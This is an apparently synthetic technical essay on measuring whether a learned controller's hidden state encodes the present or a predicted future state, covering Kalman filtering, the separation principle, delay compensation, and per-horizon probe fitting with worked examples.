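# Whether learned controllers represent the present or the predicted future state

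## Controllers, hidden states and the question of timing

A learned controller, also called a policy or agent, is a system, usually a neural network, trained to choose actions from observations instead of being programmed with rules for doing so. Learned controllers play video games, keep four-legged robots on their feet and drive cars. While a controller runs, its network holds a changing pattern of numbers from which an investigator can often calculate facts about the surroundings, such as where a ball is or how far a joint has bent. The investigator usually checks the calculation against the surroundings at the same instant, but the pattern might better match the surroundings as they were a moment ago or as they will be a moment from now.

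Measuring whether a learned controller represents the present state or the predicted future state is harder than it looks, because the world at one moment closely resembles the world a moment later. It helps to first work out what a competent controller would have to represent, which depends on the task, and above all on how noisy and how delayed its information is.

### A car and its network

A network that steers a car along a winding road might take in sensor readings, such as a satellite fix of the car's position and a camera's measurement of its distance to the edge line, and output a steering angle. The *state* of the environment is the set of variables that, together with future actions, determines the probability of everything that happens next. For the car, these variables include speed and heading as well as position. Lee (2026) sets this point as an exercise in the lecture notes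 *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. Two trajectories can pass through the same position at different velocities and then diverge, so position alone is not a state. For some machines, the state also includes actuator temperature, battery charge or the previous command.

A controller has full observation if every reading gives the whole state without error. The steering network has only partial observation because its satellite fix is off by a few metres and no sensor reports the heading.

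The *hidden state*, written $h_t$, is the network's internal activity at time $t$. In a recurrent network, each hidden state depends on the one before it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, write each new hidden state as a function of the old hidden state, the action just taken and the new observation. A network without recurrence also has a hidden state, but it depends only on the current input.

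A *readout* is a function that turns the hidden state into an estimate of some environment variable. Some controllers have a built-in readout, such as an extra output of the steering network that reports the car's position. More often, the investigator records many hidden states and the car's true position at each, then trains a small function to estimate the position from the hidden state. This is a fitted readout, or probe. With either kind, the investigator has to choose which times to compare. If the hidden state comes from time $t$ and the environment state from time $t+k$, the gap $k$ is the *horizon*, which is negative for the past, zero for the present and positive for the future.

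An accurate readout of the car's position from the steering network may give its past, present or future position. The position is past if the network only passes along its last reading, which took time to arrive. It is present if the network corrects for the car's motion since that reading, and future if the network predicts where the car will be when the wheels respond. A hidden state with hundreds of units can hold all three at once, in which case readouts at several horizons will all do well and the network has no single horizon.

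### Noise and the belief state

A controller that observes the full state without delay needs no memory. Lee finds the best action at a state by minimising the immediate cost plus the lowest achievable cost from the next state onward. Both terms depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the car got there, so a fixed rule that maps each reading to a steering angle can be optimal.

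A controller that observes only part of the state can use memory to infer the rest. *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Wigren, 2023) describes a crude way to do this, which is to treat the entire record of measurements and commands as the state. Because that record grows without limit, practitioners often keep only a recent window. A well-known game-playing network, for example, used the last four observations. This works only if the missing variables can be inferred from the window, as a car's velocity can be from two successive positions. If the car passed a road sign a minute ago, a short window will no longer contain it. A recurrent network can instead compress the whole record into its hidden state.

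In theory, the compressed version should contain the *belief state*, which is the probability distribution over the present state given everything the controller has observed and done so far. Lambrechts and colleagues state that the belief state is enough, without the history behind it, to compute the total reward a controller can expect if it performs a certain action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The old belief, the last action and the new observation are also enough to compute the new belief. A recurrent network's hidden state has the same form of update, so it is natural to look for a belief state inside one. However, a controller may be able to act well with less information than the belief state contains.

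When motion and measurement are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the belief state is a bell curve, and two numbers describe it, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The procedure that keeps them up to date is the Kalman filter. Im (2024), in *Notes on Kalman Filter (KF, EKF, ESKF, IEKF, IESKF)*, gives the one-dimensional version as two steps. The first, *predict*, moves the old belief by the commanded displacement $u_t$ and widens it, because motion is never exact:

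$$\bar\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad \bar\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_{t-1}^2 + \sigma_{\text{motion}}^2$$

The second, *correct*, pulls the result towards the new reading $z_t$:

$$K_t = \frac{\bar\sigma_t^2}{\bar\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}, \qquad \mu_t = \bar\mu_t + K_t\,(z_t - \bar\mu_t), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = (1-K_t)\,\bar\sigma_t^2$$

The weight $K_t$, called the Kalman gain, lies between 0 and 1. It is lower when the sensor is noisy, so the estimate relies more on the prediction, and higher when the motion is erratic.

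The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. The car travels at 10 m/s and gets a satellite fix once a second. The filter's current estimate is that the car is 50 m along the road, with a variance of 3 m². Each second of driving adds 1 m² of variance, and each fix has a variance of 12 m², an error of about 3.5 m. The predict step moves the mean to 60 m and raises the variance to 4 m². The next fix places the car at 64 m. The gain is 4/(4+12), or one quarter, so the filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way from 60 m to 64 m, which gives 61 m. The variance drops back to 3 m², and the cycle repeats. If the car enters a tunnel and the fixes stop, the filter runs only the predict step, so the mean keeps advancing by 10 m a second while the variance rises to 4, 5 and then 6 m².

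The name "predict step" can mislead, because the step starts from a belief about a second ago and produces a belief about now. Im distinguishes three problems by the time of the quantity they estimate: filtering concerns the moment of the latest observation, smoothing an earlier moment, and prediction a later one. The Kalman filter does filtering. A network that implemented it perfectly would contain a model of the car's motion and use that model at every step, but its final estimate would still describe the present.

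### Acting on the present estimate alone

For one important class of problems, a controller can act optimally using only a good estimate of the present state. These problems have linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, which penalizes the square of the error and the square of the effort. The controller that solves them is called the linear-quadratic controller. If the state $x$ were visible, the best command would be a multiple of it, $u = -g\,x$. The *separation principle* holds that when the state is not visible, the best command is $u = -g\,\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the mean of the belief state and $g$ is the same number. The designer can therefore build the estimator and the control rule separately, then use the estimate in the rule.

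Lee's proof is short enough to follow in one dimension. Let $x$ be the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane. The expected cost splits into a part that no command can change and a part that accumulates $r\,(u + g x)^2$ over time, where $r$ is the price of effort. With $x$ visible, the controller would make this square zero. With $x$ hidden, write it as the estimate plus an error whose average, given the measurements, is zero. The average of the square then becomes

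$$r\,(u + g\hat x)^2 + r\,g^2\sigma^2$$

The first term vanishes when $u = -g\hat x$. The second depends on the uncertainty $\sigma^2$, which steering does not affect. A known command moves the car and the estimate by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Therefore, no command can do better than $u = -g\hat x$.

*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux (2011)* warns that the result is less obvious than it looks, because a nonlinear control rule can make the distribution non-Gaussian. Some early treatments overlooked this when they compared the linear rule with alternatives. The Gaussian assumption matters less than the other two. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information (2019)* extends the principle to an initial state with any distribution and attributes the result to linearity and the quadratic cost, though the estimate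 then becomes harder to compute.

Such a controller takes account of the future, yet it need not represent any future state. Its foresight sits in the gain $g$, which the designer computes in advance by working backwards from the end of the task. One of Lee's exercises shows how. A command changes $x$ directly, effort costs $r$ per unit squared, and a penalty with weight $s$ falls on whatever distance remains at a final time $t_f$. The optimal gain is

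$$g(t) = \frac{s}{r + s\,(t_f - t)}$$

With $r = s = 1$ and time in seconds, the gain is 1/11 ten seconds before the deadline, 1/2 one second before it and 1 at the end. The controller therefore corrects the same offset from the middle of the lane gently early on and firmly near the deadline. It does this by multiplying an estimate of the present state by a gain from a schedule, without predicting where the car will be. A trained network's weights can encode such a schedule, so well-timed behaviour is poor evidence that the hidden state represents the future.

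Outside this class, the mean of the belief is no longer enough. Lee lists what can break the principle, including nonlinear dynamics, constraints on the commands, and sensors whose quality depends on what the controller does. A driver who moves out from behind a lorry to see the road steers partly to gain information, which a rule that uses only $\hat x$ cannot take into account. Because the principle can fail for nonlinear systems, Zhang and colleagues train their estimator, a recurrent network, together with the network that acts on its output. A weaker form of separation holds much more widely. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information (2025)*, the controller acts on the full conditional distribution of the state instead of its mean. That distribution still describes the present state. Noise and missing readings mean that a controller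 needs memory and a model of motion, but they do not by themselves require it to represent a future state in its activity.

### Delay

When sensor readings arrive late, a controller must predict even to estimate the car's present position. If a reading takes 0.2 s to arrive and the car is moving at 10 m/s, the car is by then 2 m past the position the reading describes. On a bend, a controller that steers by the raw reading turns the wheel for a stretch of road already behind the car. It also keeps correcting an offset that its earlier corrections have removed, which can make the car weave.

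The delay in animals is of the same order. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (Volkinshtein and Meir, 2009) puts it at up to 200–300 milliseconds for arm movements that primates guide by sight. A fast arm movement lasts about 150 milliseconds, so it can end before any visual feedback about its start arrives.

The old reading alone is not enough to make the prediction, because the network has sent more steering commands during those 0.2 s and the car has responded to them. The controller therefore has to store its recent commands and combine them with the reading. If the car follows known equations without noise, the controller can calculate the present state exactly by starting from the state 0.2 s ago, applying the stored commands in order, and solving the equations up to now.

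A lag between command and movement, by contrast, gives the controller a reason to represent a future state. Suppose the sensors are instant but the steering motor takes 0.1 s to turn the wheels. A command sent now will take effect when the car is a metre further down the road, so it should suit the car's state there. The controller does not have to represent that future state, because it could instead represent the present state and the commands already on their way to the wheels. The two descriptions are interchangeable when there is no noise, since the present state and the pending commands determine the state in 0.1 s. Strictly, the pending commands are part of the present state, because the probabilities of what happens next depend on them.

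With both delays, the controller has to compensate for a total of 0.3 s, because its reading describes the car 0.2 s ago and its command takes effect 0.1 s from now. The car travels 3 m in that time.

### The Smith predictor

Engineers had a standard device for this long before anyone trained a network to drive. O. J. M. Smith published it in 1957, for industrial processes in which a change at the inlet takes a long time to show at the outlet, and it bears his name. The Smith predictor runs a simulation of the machine next to the real one and sends both the same commands. The simulation has no delay, so its output $m(t)$ is available at once. The device also stores that output and compares the value from one delay ago, $m(t-D)$, with the reading $y(t)$ that has only now come in. The control rule receives

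$$m(t) + \big[\,y(t) - m(t-D)\,\big]$$

Suppose the simulation puts the car with the slow sensor at 101.5 m now and at 99.5 m 0.2 s ago. The sensor's reading for that earlier moment is 100 m. The simulation was half a metre short, so the device adds half a metre to the current estimate and passes on 102 m. If the simulation is exact and nothing disturbs the car, the correction is always zero, the control rule gets the simulated position without delay, and the designer can choose the gain as if there were no delay. In this example, an imperfect simulation causes only a limited error. If it has the car moving at 11 m/s instead of 10, it adds 2.2 m of travel since the reading instead of 2 m, so the result is 0.2 m out. That error does not build up, because each new reading replaces the last.

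Whether a Smith predictor's output describes the present or the future depends on where the delay is in the loop. If the delay is in the sensor, the output estimates the car's present position, but if it is in the steering motor, the same arithmetic gives the car's future position, when the command takes effect. An investigator who found this computation inside a network would therefore also need to know where the delay is to tell which position it represents.

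The basic device does not account for sensor noise. Volkinshtein and Meir report two results for linear systems. Kleinman showed in 1969 that with noise, delay and a quadratic cost, the optimal controller is a Kalman filter followed by a predictor. The filter estimates the state that the delayed readings describe, and the predictor projects that estimate forward. Mirkin and Raskin showed in 2003 that every controller able to stabilise such a delayed system, optimal or not, has this estimator and predictor structure.

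### Must a delayed controller contain a forward model?

Real arms and cars are not linear, and nobody knows what cost, if any, a brain minimises. Volkinshtein and Meir therefore asked whether prediction is unavoidable in general. A forward model, in the usual sense, is a mechanism that computes the next state from the present state and an action. Volkinshtein and Meir use a definition of their own. Their controller receives the state with a delay $D$ and has a memory $c_t$. It possesses a forward model if there is a function $F$ such that

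$$x_t = F(c_t,\; x_{t-D})$$

at all times, from every starting state and after every sequence of tasks. In words, the memory and the late reading together pin down the present state.

Their theorem states that a controller must have a forward model in this sense if the machine is deterministic, the controller performs every possible sequence of tasks correctly from any starting state, and a new task can arrive at any moment. The theorem also requires that no permitted command takes the machine outside the set of states under consideration, and that the commands vary continuously except for isolated jumps. The most important condition is that, for any two distinct states, some task calls for different commands at the start.

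The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the controller has no forward model. Then on two occasions its memory and its late reading are identical, but the machine is in different states. If the controller is given the same task on both occasions, and that task requires different commands from the two states, it will issue the same command both times because it has the same information. That command is wrong on one occasion, which contradicts the assumption that the controller always performs correctly.

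Their simplest example concerns a single variable $x$ between −1 and 1 that the controller must bring to a target as fast as possible, with commands limited to the same range. The best policy is full force towards the target. If the target can lie anywhere in the range, the theorem applies, because for any two states the experimenter can place the target halfway between them, and the right commands are then opposite. If the only targets are −1 and 1, full force left for −1 and full force right for 1 is optimal from every state, so the controller can ignore the state and needs no memory or forward model.

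In a second example, a model of human reaching, whether the theorem applies depends on whether the movement time varies. The controller must bring a hand to rest at a target after a time $T$, as smoothly as possible. The best opening command depends on the hand's state only through a weighted sum of its position, velocity and acceleration. If $T$ is fixed, infinitely many pairs of states share the same sum and require the same opening command whatever the target, so the proof fails. If $T$ varies from task to task, the weights vary with it, and two distinct states can have the same sum for at most two values of $T$. They require different opening commands at every other value, so the theorem holds. Volkinshtein and Meir add that the proof's failure for fixed $T$ does not show that the controller can do without a forward model, since their conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

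The theorem supports less about learned controllers than its title suggests. Its proof assumes exact performance on a deterministic machine, whereas trained networks perform approximately and in noisy conditions. Volkinshtein and Meir expect an approximate version to hold, with a probability distribution in place of the exact state, but they left it for future work. Their definition also requires only that the present state follow from the information the controller has. A controller that keeps an unprocessed list of its last commands would qualify, even if no part of it ever computes the present state from that list. A simple fitted readout could then fail even where $F$ exists. In this respect the result resembles the good regulator theorem, an older argument that infers an internal model from successful control. Volkinshtein and Meir's theorem covers only delays in the observations, so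 the state that the controller must be able to recover is the present one, even though recovering it takes prediction.

### The horizon each controller should favour

For each kind of controller, these arguments give the horizon at which we expect a readout of position to be most accurate, which is the lowest point on the error curve (readout error plotted against horizon). The table applies the arguments to the car, with a sensor delay of 0.2 s and a steering delay of 0.1 s in the rows that mention those delays.

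| Controller | What its task calls for | Best horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the last reading, sensor delay | Nothing beyond the reading | −0.2 s |
| Full observation, no delay | The current reading | 0 |
| Noisy or missing readings, no delay | A belief state | 0 |
| Compensates for sensor delay | The old reading carried forward by 0.2 s | 0 |
| Compensates for steering delay | The state when the command takes hold | +0.1 s, or 0 if it keeps a list of pending commands |
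| Compensates for both delays | The old reading carried forward by 0.3 s | +0.1 s, or 0 if it keeps a list of pending commands |
| Plans a path before acting | A series of future states | Several, from 0 to the end of the plan |

The last row represents controllers that solve a new short planning problem at every step, as in model predictive control. These controllers explicitly compute a sequence of future states, and a learned controller that did something similar could support readouts at many horizons.

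A trained network may fall between these cases. A network that allowed for only half of the car's motion during the sensor delay would place the car 1 m beyond the last reading instead of 2 m, and its readout would be most accurate at a horizon of −0.1 s. The network would still be predicting, even though its best horizon is in the past.

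## Measuring readout error across past, present and future

The best horizons in the table are predictions, and an investigator can test them by plotting a trained network's error curve. Fitting one small regression per horizon is routine, but the decisions around the fitting need more care because several can move the curve's minimum by more than the 0.1 or 0.2 s at issue for the car.

### Collecting the data

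The investigator first picks a variable and a coordinate frame. For the steering network, position could mean distance along the road, a point on a map or the sideways offset from the middle of the lane, and a hidden state may encode one of these without the others. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, could decode a foraging game agent's position relative to its starting point but not relative to its own body. A frame attached to the car also needs a time, because the location of "ten metres ahead of the car" depends on whether the car's heading at time $t$ or at $t+k$ defines "ahead". Unless the investigator fixes the frame at one moment, the target's measured motion will include the effect of the car's turning.

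The controller then runs with its weights frozen while a log records the hidden state and the true state at every step. The runs should vary in speed, route and starting point. If the car always drives the same road at 10 m/s, its position at one time fixes its position at every other time, and no analysis of the log can show whether the hidden state represents the past, present or future position.

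Next, the investigator divides the runs, or episodes, into a training set and a test set, keeping each episode whole. Neighbouring steps are almost identical, so if single steps were assigned to the test set at random, the training set would contain a near copy of each one. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied language models that edit and test software over dozens of steps. They had up to ten runs at each task, so they also kept all the runs at a task in the same set. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the last 25%. That removes most near copies, but it tests the readout only on arenas used in training, and only on late behaviour, when the agents have largely mapped the arena and are returning to known food.

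Every horizon should also use the same hidden states. A hidden state ten steps before the end of a run can be paired with a state at $k=5$ but not at $k=50$, so short horizons would otherwise include the ends of runs and long ones would not. Silva and colleagues, whose longest horizon was 50 steps, dropped the last 50 steps of every run. Looking 50 steps back as well would require dropping the first 50. These exclusions narrow the sample, since only 12,183 of Silva and colleagues' 22,714 runs reached 50 steps.

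### Fitting one readout per horizon

For each horizon $k$, the investigator fits a linear readout of the chosen variable $y$:

$$\hat y_{t+k} = A_k h_t + b_k$$

Ridge regression picks the weights $A_k$ and the intercept $b_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert y_{t+k} - A_k h_t - b_k \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A_k \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the training steps. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, with a strength $\alpha$ that the investigator sets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues read two coordinates from 512 units, which takes 1,024 weights per horizon, and they added the penalty because some units stayed inactive for entire episodes. Without it, the regression can give huge, nearly cancelling weights to units that barely vary or that duplicate each other, and these weights fail on new data.

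If $H$ is the matrix of training hidden states, one row per step, and $Y_k$ holds the matching targets, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is

$$A_k^\top = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top Y_k$$

Every horizon uses the same hidden states, so $H^\top H$ is the same for all of them, and fitting a hundred horizons takes little more computation than fitting one. The investigator chooses $\alpha$ separately for each horizon, using a third set of episodes, because a penalty tuned at $k=0$ and used at every horizon would give the present an advantage.

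The investigator computes the error curve from the test episodes alone and adds confidence intervals. Consecutive steps are so alike that 100,000 steps from 200 episodes may hold little more independent evidence than 200 observations. A sound way to get intervals is therefore to draw 200 episodes at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the whole curve, and do this a thousand times. The spread of the curves at each horizon gives the error bars, and the spread in the location of their lowest points gives an interval for the best horizon, usually the number of interest. This interval can be narrow even where the error bars overlap, because errors at neighbouring horizons tend to rise and fall together. All these intervals reflect only the choice of episodes. A network trained from a different random start might have a different curve, so the investigator should repeat the analysis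 on several networks.

The lowest point will rarely fall exactly on a time step. If the lowest error is $E_0$ at horizon $k_0$, and the errors one step $\Delta$ before and after it are $E_-$ and $E_+$, the parabola through the three points has its minimum at

$$k^* = k_0 + \frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{E_- - E_+}{E_- - 2E_0 + E_+}$$

A last check is to run the same analysis on targets unrelated to the hidden states. When Silva and colleagues shuffled their labels, their readouts performed no better than chance. For a variable that changes slowly, pairing the hidden states of one episode with the true states of another is a stricter test, because it preserves the slow drift that can produce accidental matches, whereas shuffling individual steps destroys it.

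### Refitting the readout or keeping it fixed

The procedure so far fits new weights at each horizon to measure how much information about the environment at $t+k$ a linear function can extract from the hidden state at $t$. A different test uses a single readout, either built in or fitted at $k=0$, and compares its output at $t$ with the true state at each $t+k$ to find which moment the output most resembles. Both tests produce a plot of error against horizon, so they are easy to confuse, but they can give opposite answers for the same network.

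Refitting has a long history in the study of reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed internal weights and a trained readout. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020) gives the original definition of a network's memory capacity as the sum of the R² values from separate regressions, one for each past input. Mullarkey and Marzen (2025), in *New analytic formulae for memory and prediction functions in reservoir computers*, use the same quantity for both directions of time:

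$$R^2(k) = \frac{p_k^\top C^{-1} p_k}{\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the covariance between the hidden state at $t$ and the variable at $t+k$, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state, and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variable's variance. The formula gives the R² that refitting would reach with unlimited data and no penalty.

A network can score highly at a future horizon without computing a forecast. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, analysed a network with one unit that multiplies its old value by a weight $W$ and adds the latest input at each step. One of her inputs was a signal whose autocorrelation is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$ with each step of lag. For this signal, the R² values summed over all future horizons are highest at $W=0$, when the unit stores only the last input. Its R² is then 0.82 for the next input and 0.30 for the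 input five steps after that. All of the forecasting happens in the readout weight, which is refitted for each horizon to scale down the stored value. As $W$ approaches 1, the summed R² for the past reaches its maximum, while the sum for the future falls to zero.

Silva and colleagues studied coding agents, fitting a separate readout for each horizon from 0 to 50 steps ahead to predict whether the code would pass its tests at that point. They scored each readout by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random passing case than to a random failing one, so 0.5 is chance. For one of the two models, the best AUC on two sets of programming tasks was about 0.77 and 0.82 for the present code, fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, and levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 by 50 steps. They conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written. However, runs had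 a median of 52 steps and only two edits, and a label stays the same until the next edit. A readout of whether the present code passes would therefore predict the later label above chance even if the network represented nothing about the future. The explanation for the plateau may be simpler still, since a hidden state that reflects the task's difficulty would predict success equally well at any distance.

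A fixed readout cannot adapt to each horizon in this way, but if it is fitted at $k=0$, its weights are chosen to match the present. If the hidden state holds the full present state, the readout will match the present best however the network uses that information. A best horizon of zero is therefore weak evidence of what the network represents, and a nonzero one is stronger evidence. Built-in readouts have the same limitation when the designer trained them on the present, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did with an output that reports the agent's position.

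In the car example, a readout's intercept can also hide the network's delay. Suppose a network only passes on its last position reading, which is 0.2 s old, and the car's speed varies from run to run around an average of 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Taken at face value, the network's number matches the car's position 0.2 s ago, as in the table. A readout refitted at each horizon also does best at −0.2 s, because at other horizons it would need the speed, which the hidden state lacks. But a readout fitted at $k=0$ learns an intercept that adds the average travel of 2 m. If that readout is kept fixed, its output matches the car's position at a horizon of about −0.01 s, so the network appears to have almost no delay even though it makes no correction for it. The sideways offset from the middle of the lane is a better variable for this test, because it drifts left as often as right,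 so its average travel is zero and the intercept can't correct for the delay.

### A worked example with an oscillator

A weight on a frictionless spring makes the difference between the tests exact. Let its position be $x$ and its velocity $v$, with a frequency of 1 radian per second, so that one full swing takes 6.28 s. Its position $k$ seconds from now is

$$x(t+k) = x\cos k + v\sin k$$

Averaged over full swings, $x^2$ and $v^2$ have the same value $\sigma^2$, and the product $xv$ averages zero.

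Suppose first that the hidden state is the single number $x + 0.5v$. Its variance is $\sigma^2(1 + 0.25)$, and its covariance with the position at $t+k$ is $\sigma^2(\cos k + 0.5\sin k)$. The R² of a refitted readout is therefore

$$R^2(k) = \frac{(\cos k + 0.5\sin k)^2}{1.25} = \cos^2(k - 0.464)$$

where 0.464 is the angle whose tangent is 0.5. R² is 0.80 at the present and 1.00 at 0.464 s ahead. The hidden state is in fact 1.118 times the position at that later moment, so the readout only has to rescale it. An investigator who sampled the curve every 0.1 s would find the lowest error at 0.5 s, and the parabola formula would correct this to 0.464 s.

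A very common type of controller also computes this hidden state. *PID Control*, a textbook chapter, describes controllers that act on the present error plus a constant $T_d$ times its rate of change. It interprets the sum as a forecast of the error $T_d$ ahead, made by extending the tangent to the error curve. With $T_d = 0.5$ s, the forecast is for half a second ahead, but because the swing curves away from the tangent, the sum best matches the position slightly less than that far ahead. The early peak is real in the sense that the number tracks a future position, but the number is only a weighted sum of the present position and velocity. On a frictionless spring, the two descriptions give the same number.

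Now suppose the hidden state holds $x$ and $v$ in separate units. Then $C = \sigma^2 I$ and $p_k = \sigma^2(\cos k, \sin k)$, so

$$R^2(k) = \cos^2 k + \sin^2 k = 1$$

at every horizon, past or future. The curve is flat and has no best horizon to locate. The hidden state contains exactly the present state and nothing else, and the refitted weights, $\cos k$ and $\sin k$, do all the work of moving it through time. If the investigator instead fits the readout at $k=0$ and keeps it, its output is simply $x$. The mean squared error against the position at $t+k$ is $2\sigma^2(1-\cos k)$, which gives an R² of $2\cos k - 1$, with a clear peak at the present.

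| Horizon (s) | $x+0.5v$, refitted | $x+0.5v$, fixed at $k=0$ | $x$ and $v$, refitted | $x$ and $v$, fixed at $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | −0.61 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

For the single number, the two tests nearly agree because refitting can only change its scale and sign. Even a readout fitted to the present position best matches the position 0.46 s later, because the hidden state contains nothing closer to the present one. For the pair of numbers, the refitted readout's error has no clear minimum at any time, while the fixed readout's error is lowest at the present. Real hidden states, with hundreds of units, resemble the pair more often than the single number, so a broad, flat refitted curve is the usual result and isn't evidence of long-range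 planning.

Rhythmic motion makes the best-scoring horizon ambiguous. The function $\cos^2(k-0.464)$ repeats every 3.14 s, so the single number scores 1.00 at −2.68 s as well as at 0.464 s, though the readout's sign is reversed at −2.68 s. The same would happen with a walking robot's leg, so the investigator should keep the range of horizons well under half a stride or use gaits of varying length.

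The refitted curve is flat because the spring is perfectly predictable. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* notes that when inputs are independent of each other, the R² values of a linear network, summed over all past inputs, cannot exceed its number of units. Two units can cover every moment of the spring's motion only because two numbers determine all of it. Mullarkey and Marzen use a more realistic signal, a spring with friction and random pushes. Their formula, applied to a hidden state that holds this spring's $x$ and $v$, with their values for stiffness and friction, gives an R² of 1.00 at the present, 0.96 one time unit away and 0.12 five units away in either direction. With noise, the refitted curve therefore peaks at zero again.

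### Choices that move the curve

The horizon at which a readout appears most accurate can depend on the measure of error. RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error, is in the units of the variable. R² compares the squared error with the variance of the target, which can change with the horizon. In an invented example, an agent starts every run in the centre of an arena, and its positions gradually spread out. At $k=0$ they have a standard deviation of 4 m and the readout's RMSE is 2 m, so R² is 0.75. At $k=20$ the RMSE has grown to 2.5 m but the standard deviation has grown to 6 m, so R² is 0.83. For the same network, the readout is better at the present by RMSE but better at the future horizon by R². The investigator should therefore plot both measures, along with the standard deviation of the target.

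Yes-or-no variables have a similar problem. Nearly all the code that Silva and colleagues' agents wrote for one set of tasks was free of syntax errors, so a readout that always predicts "no syntax errors" has a small average error, although its AUC is no better than chance.

A readout can score well on future position without any information about movement, because much of a future position is just the present position. Using displacement, $x(t+k) - x(t)$, as the target removes that shared part. For the oscillator with hidden state $x+0.5v$, the R² for displacement is $\cos^2(k/2 + 1.107)$. At 0.46 s ahead, the hidden state gives position perfectly but displacement with an R² of only 0.05. The displacement curve peaks at −2.21 s, where the displacement equals $-1.6(x+0.5v)$. The same hidden state therefore appears to represent the future or the distant past, depending on the target. At $k=0$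 the displacement is always zero and R² is undefined, so the curve has a gap at the present.

Both targets are valid, but readout error measures something different for each, so they belong in separate plots. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) fitted separate ridge readouts to a robot policy's features to estimate an object's current position, its future displacement and the robot's upcoming action.

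A nonlinear readout, usually a small neural network, can find information that a linear one misses. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted both kinds to networks that simulate Atari games. At one stage of a simulator called DIAMOND, R² for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout was −0.27 with a linear readout and 0.91 with a nonlinear one. A negative R² means the readout did worse than always guessing the average. At the same stage in Pong, a simpler game, the linear readout reached 0.95. Zhang used the same fixed penalty for every linear readout. On shuffled targets, these readouts scored about −0.5, where a well-tuned readout would score about zero. This suggests that the penalty was too weak and that some of the negative scores reflect overfitting.

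The type of readout can distort the error curve because it affects some horizons more than others. Imagine a ball bouncing between two walls and a hidden state that holds its exact position and velocity. A linear readout predicts the ball well until it may have hit a wall and badly afterwards, because the bounce is not a linear function of the present state. The linear curve then rises at the typical time to the next bounce, and an investigator could mistake that time for how far ahead the network predicts. A nonlinear readout can learn the bounce and keep the error low for longer, but then the readout is itself simulating the ball. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which fits a separate nonlinear readout for each distance ahead, warns that such scores depend on the readout's capacity and the target's complexity as well as on the hidden state. Plotting the linear and nonlinear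 curves together at least shows the horizons at which the choice of readout matters.

Readout accuracy can also vary by layer. Silva and colleagues sampled five depths in their models and found the readouts weakest at the first layer, best in the middle and slightly worse at the end. In Zhang's tests of a second simulator, IRIS, R² for the ball stayed between 0.84 and 0.85 at every layer of the main network. In a controller that corrects for delay, the best horizon could differ by depth, with the raw reading near the input and the corrected estimate in later layers. Pooling the layers would mix the two. An investigator who reports only the best layer has to choose it on the validation episodes, because picking the best layer at each horizon on the test set overstates accuracy at every horizon.

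### Matching the rows of the log

The simplest way to make a controller falsely appear to anticipate the future is to shift its log by one row. Within each step, the controller receives an observation, updates its hidden state and chooses an action, and then the environment changes. Google Research's *RLDS* (2021), a format for recording these steps, defines a step as the current observation, the action applied to it and the reward that follows. The agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues follow this order, computing $h_t$ after the observation of step $t$ and before the action.

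If a program saves the car's position, advances the simulation, passes the new observation to the network and then saves the hidden state in the same row, each row pairs a position with a hidden state from one step later. A network that represents the present will then appear to predict one step ahead. If the program instead saves the hidden state that the network started the step with, the network will appear one step late. At ten steps a second, one row is 0.1 s, which equals the steering delay in the car example. The first error would therefore produce the result listed in the table for a network that compensates for the delay.

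Papers can also legitimately differ in how they index time steps. In Marzen's network, the state at step $n$ has absorbed inputs only up to step $n-1$, so she counts the input at step $n$ as something to predict. For Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the hidden state at step $n$ already includes the observation at that step. A horizon of zero therefore means predicting the next input in Marzen's network, but decoding an observation already received in theirs.

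If the network receives its own action as input as soon as it has chosen it, and the log saves the hidden state after that, the hidden state contains information about the next position that the present position and velocity do not supply. Even a hidden state saved earlier contains much of this information if the policy always chooses the same action from the same hidden state. A peak one step ahead can therefore be genuine, and distinguishing it from a timing slip requires a written record of the order of events.

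Random events provide a direct test of the alignment between hidden states and targets. In a simulator, the investigator knows the error in each of the car's satellite fixes. If these errors are independent from one fix to the next, no hidden state can contain an error before the fix arrives. The investigator can fit a readout of the error at every horizon, as for position. The R² may be high at horizon zero and at negative horizons, but it should be close to zero at every positive horizon. If the readout recovers the error of the next fix, the rows are misaligned.

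## Telling anticipation from extrapolation

Correct alignment removes one false sign of foresight, but a more common one remains. A fitted readout can forecast the future from a hidden state that holds only the present, as with Marzen's one-unit network and the oscillator. In that case, the probe is extrapolating. *Anticipation* means that the hidden state contains information about the future beyond what the full present state gives. An error curve alone cannot distinguish anticipation from extrapolation by the probe.

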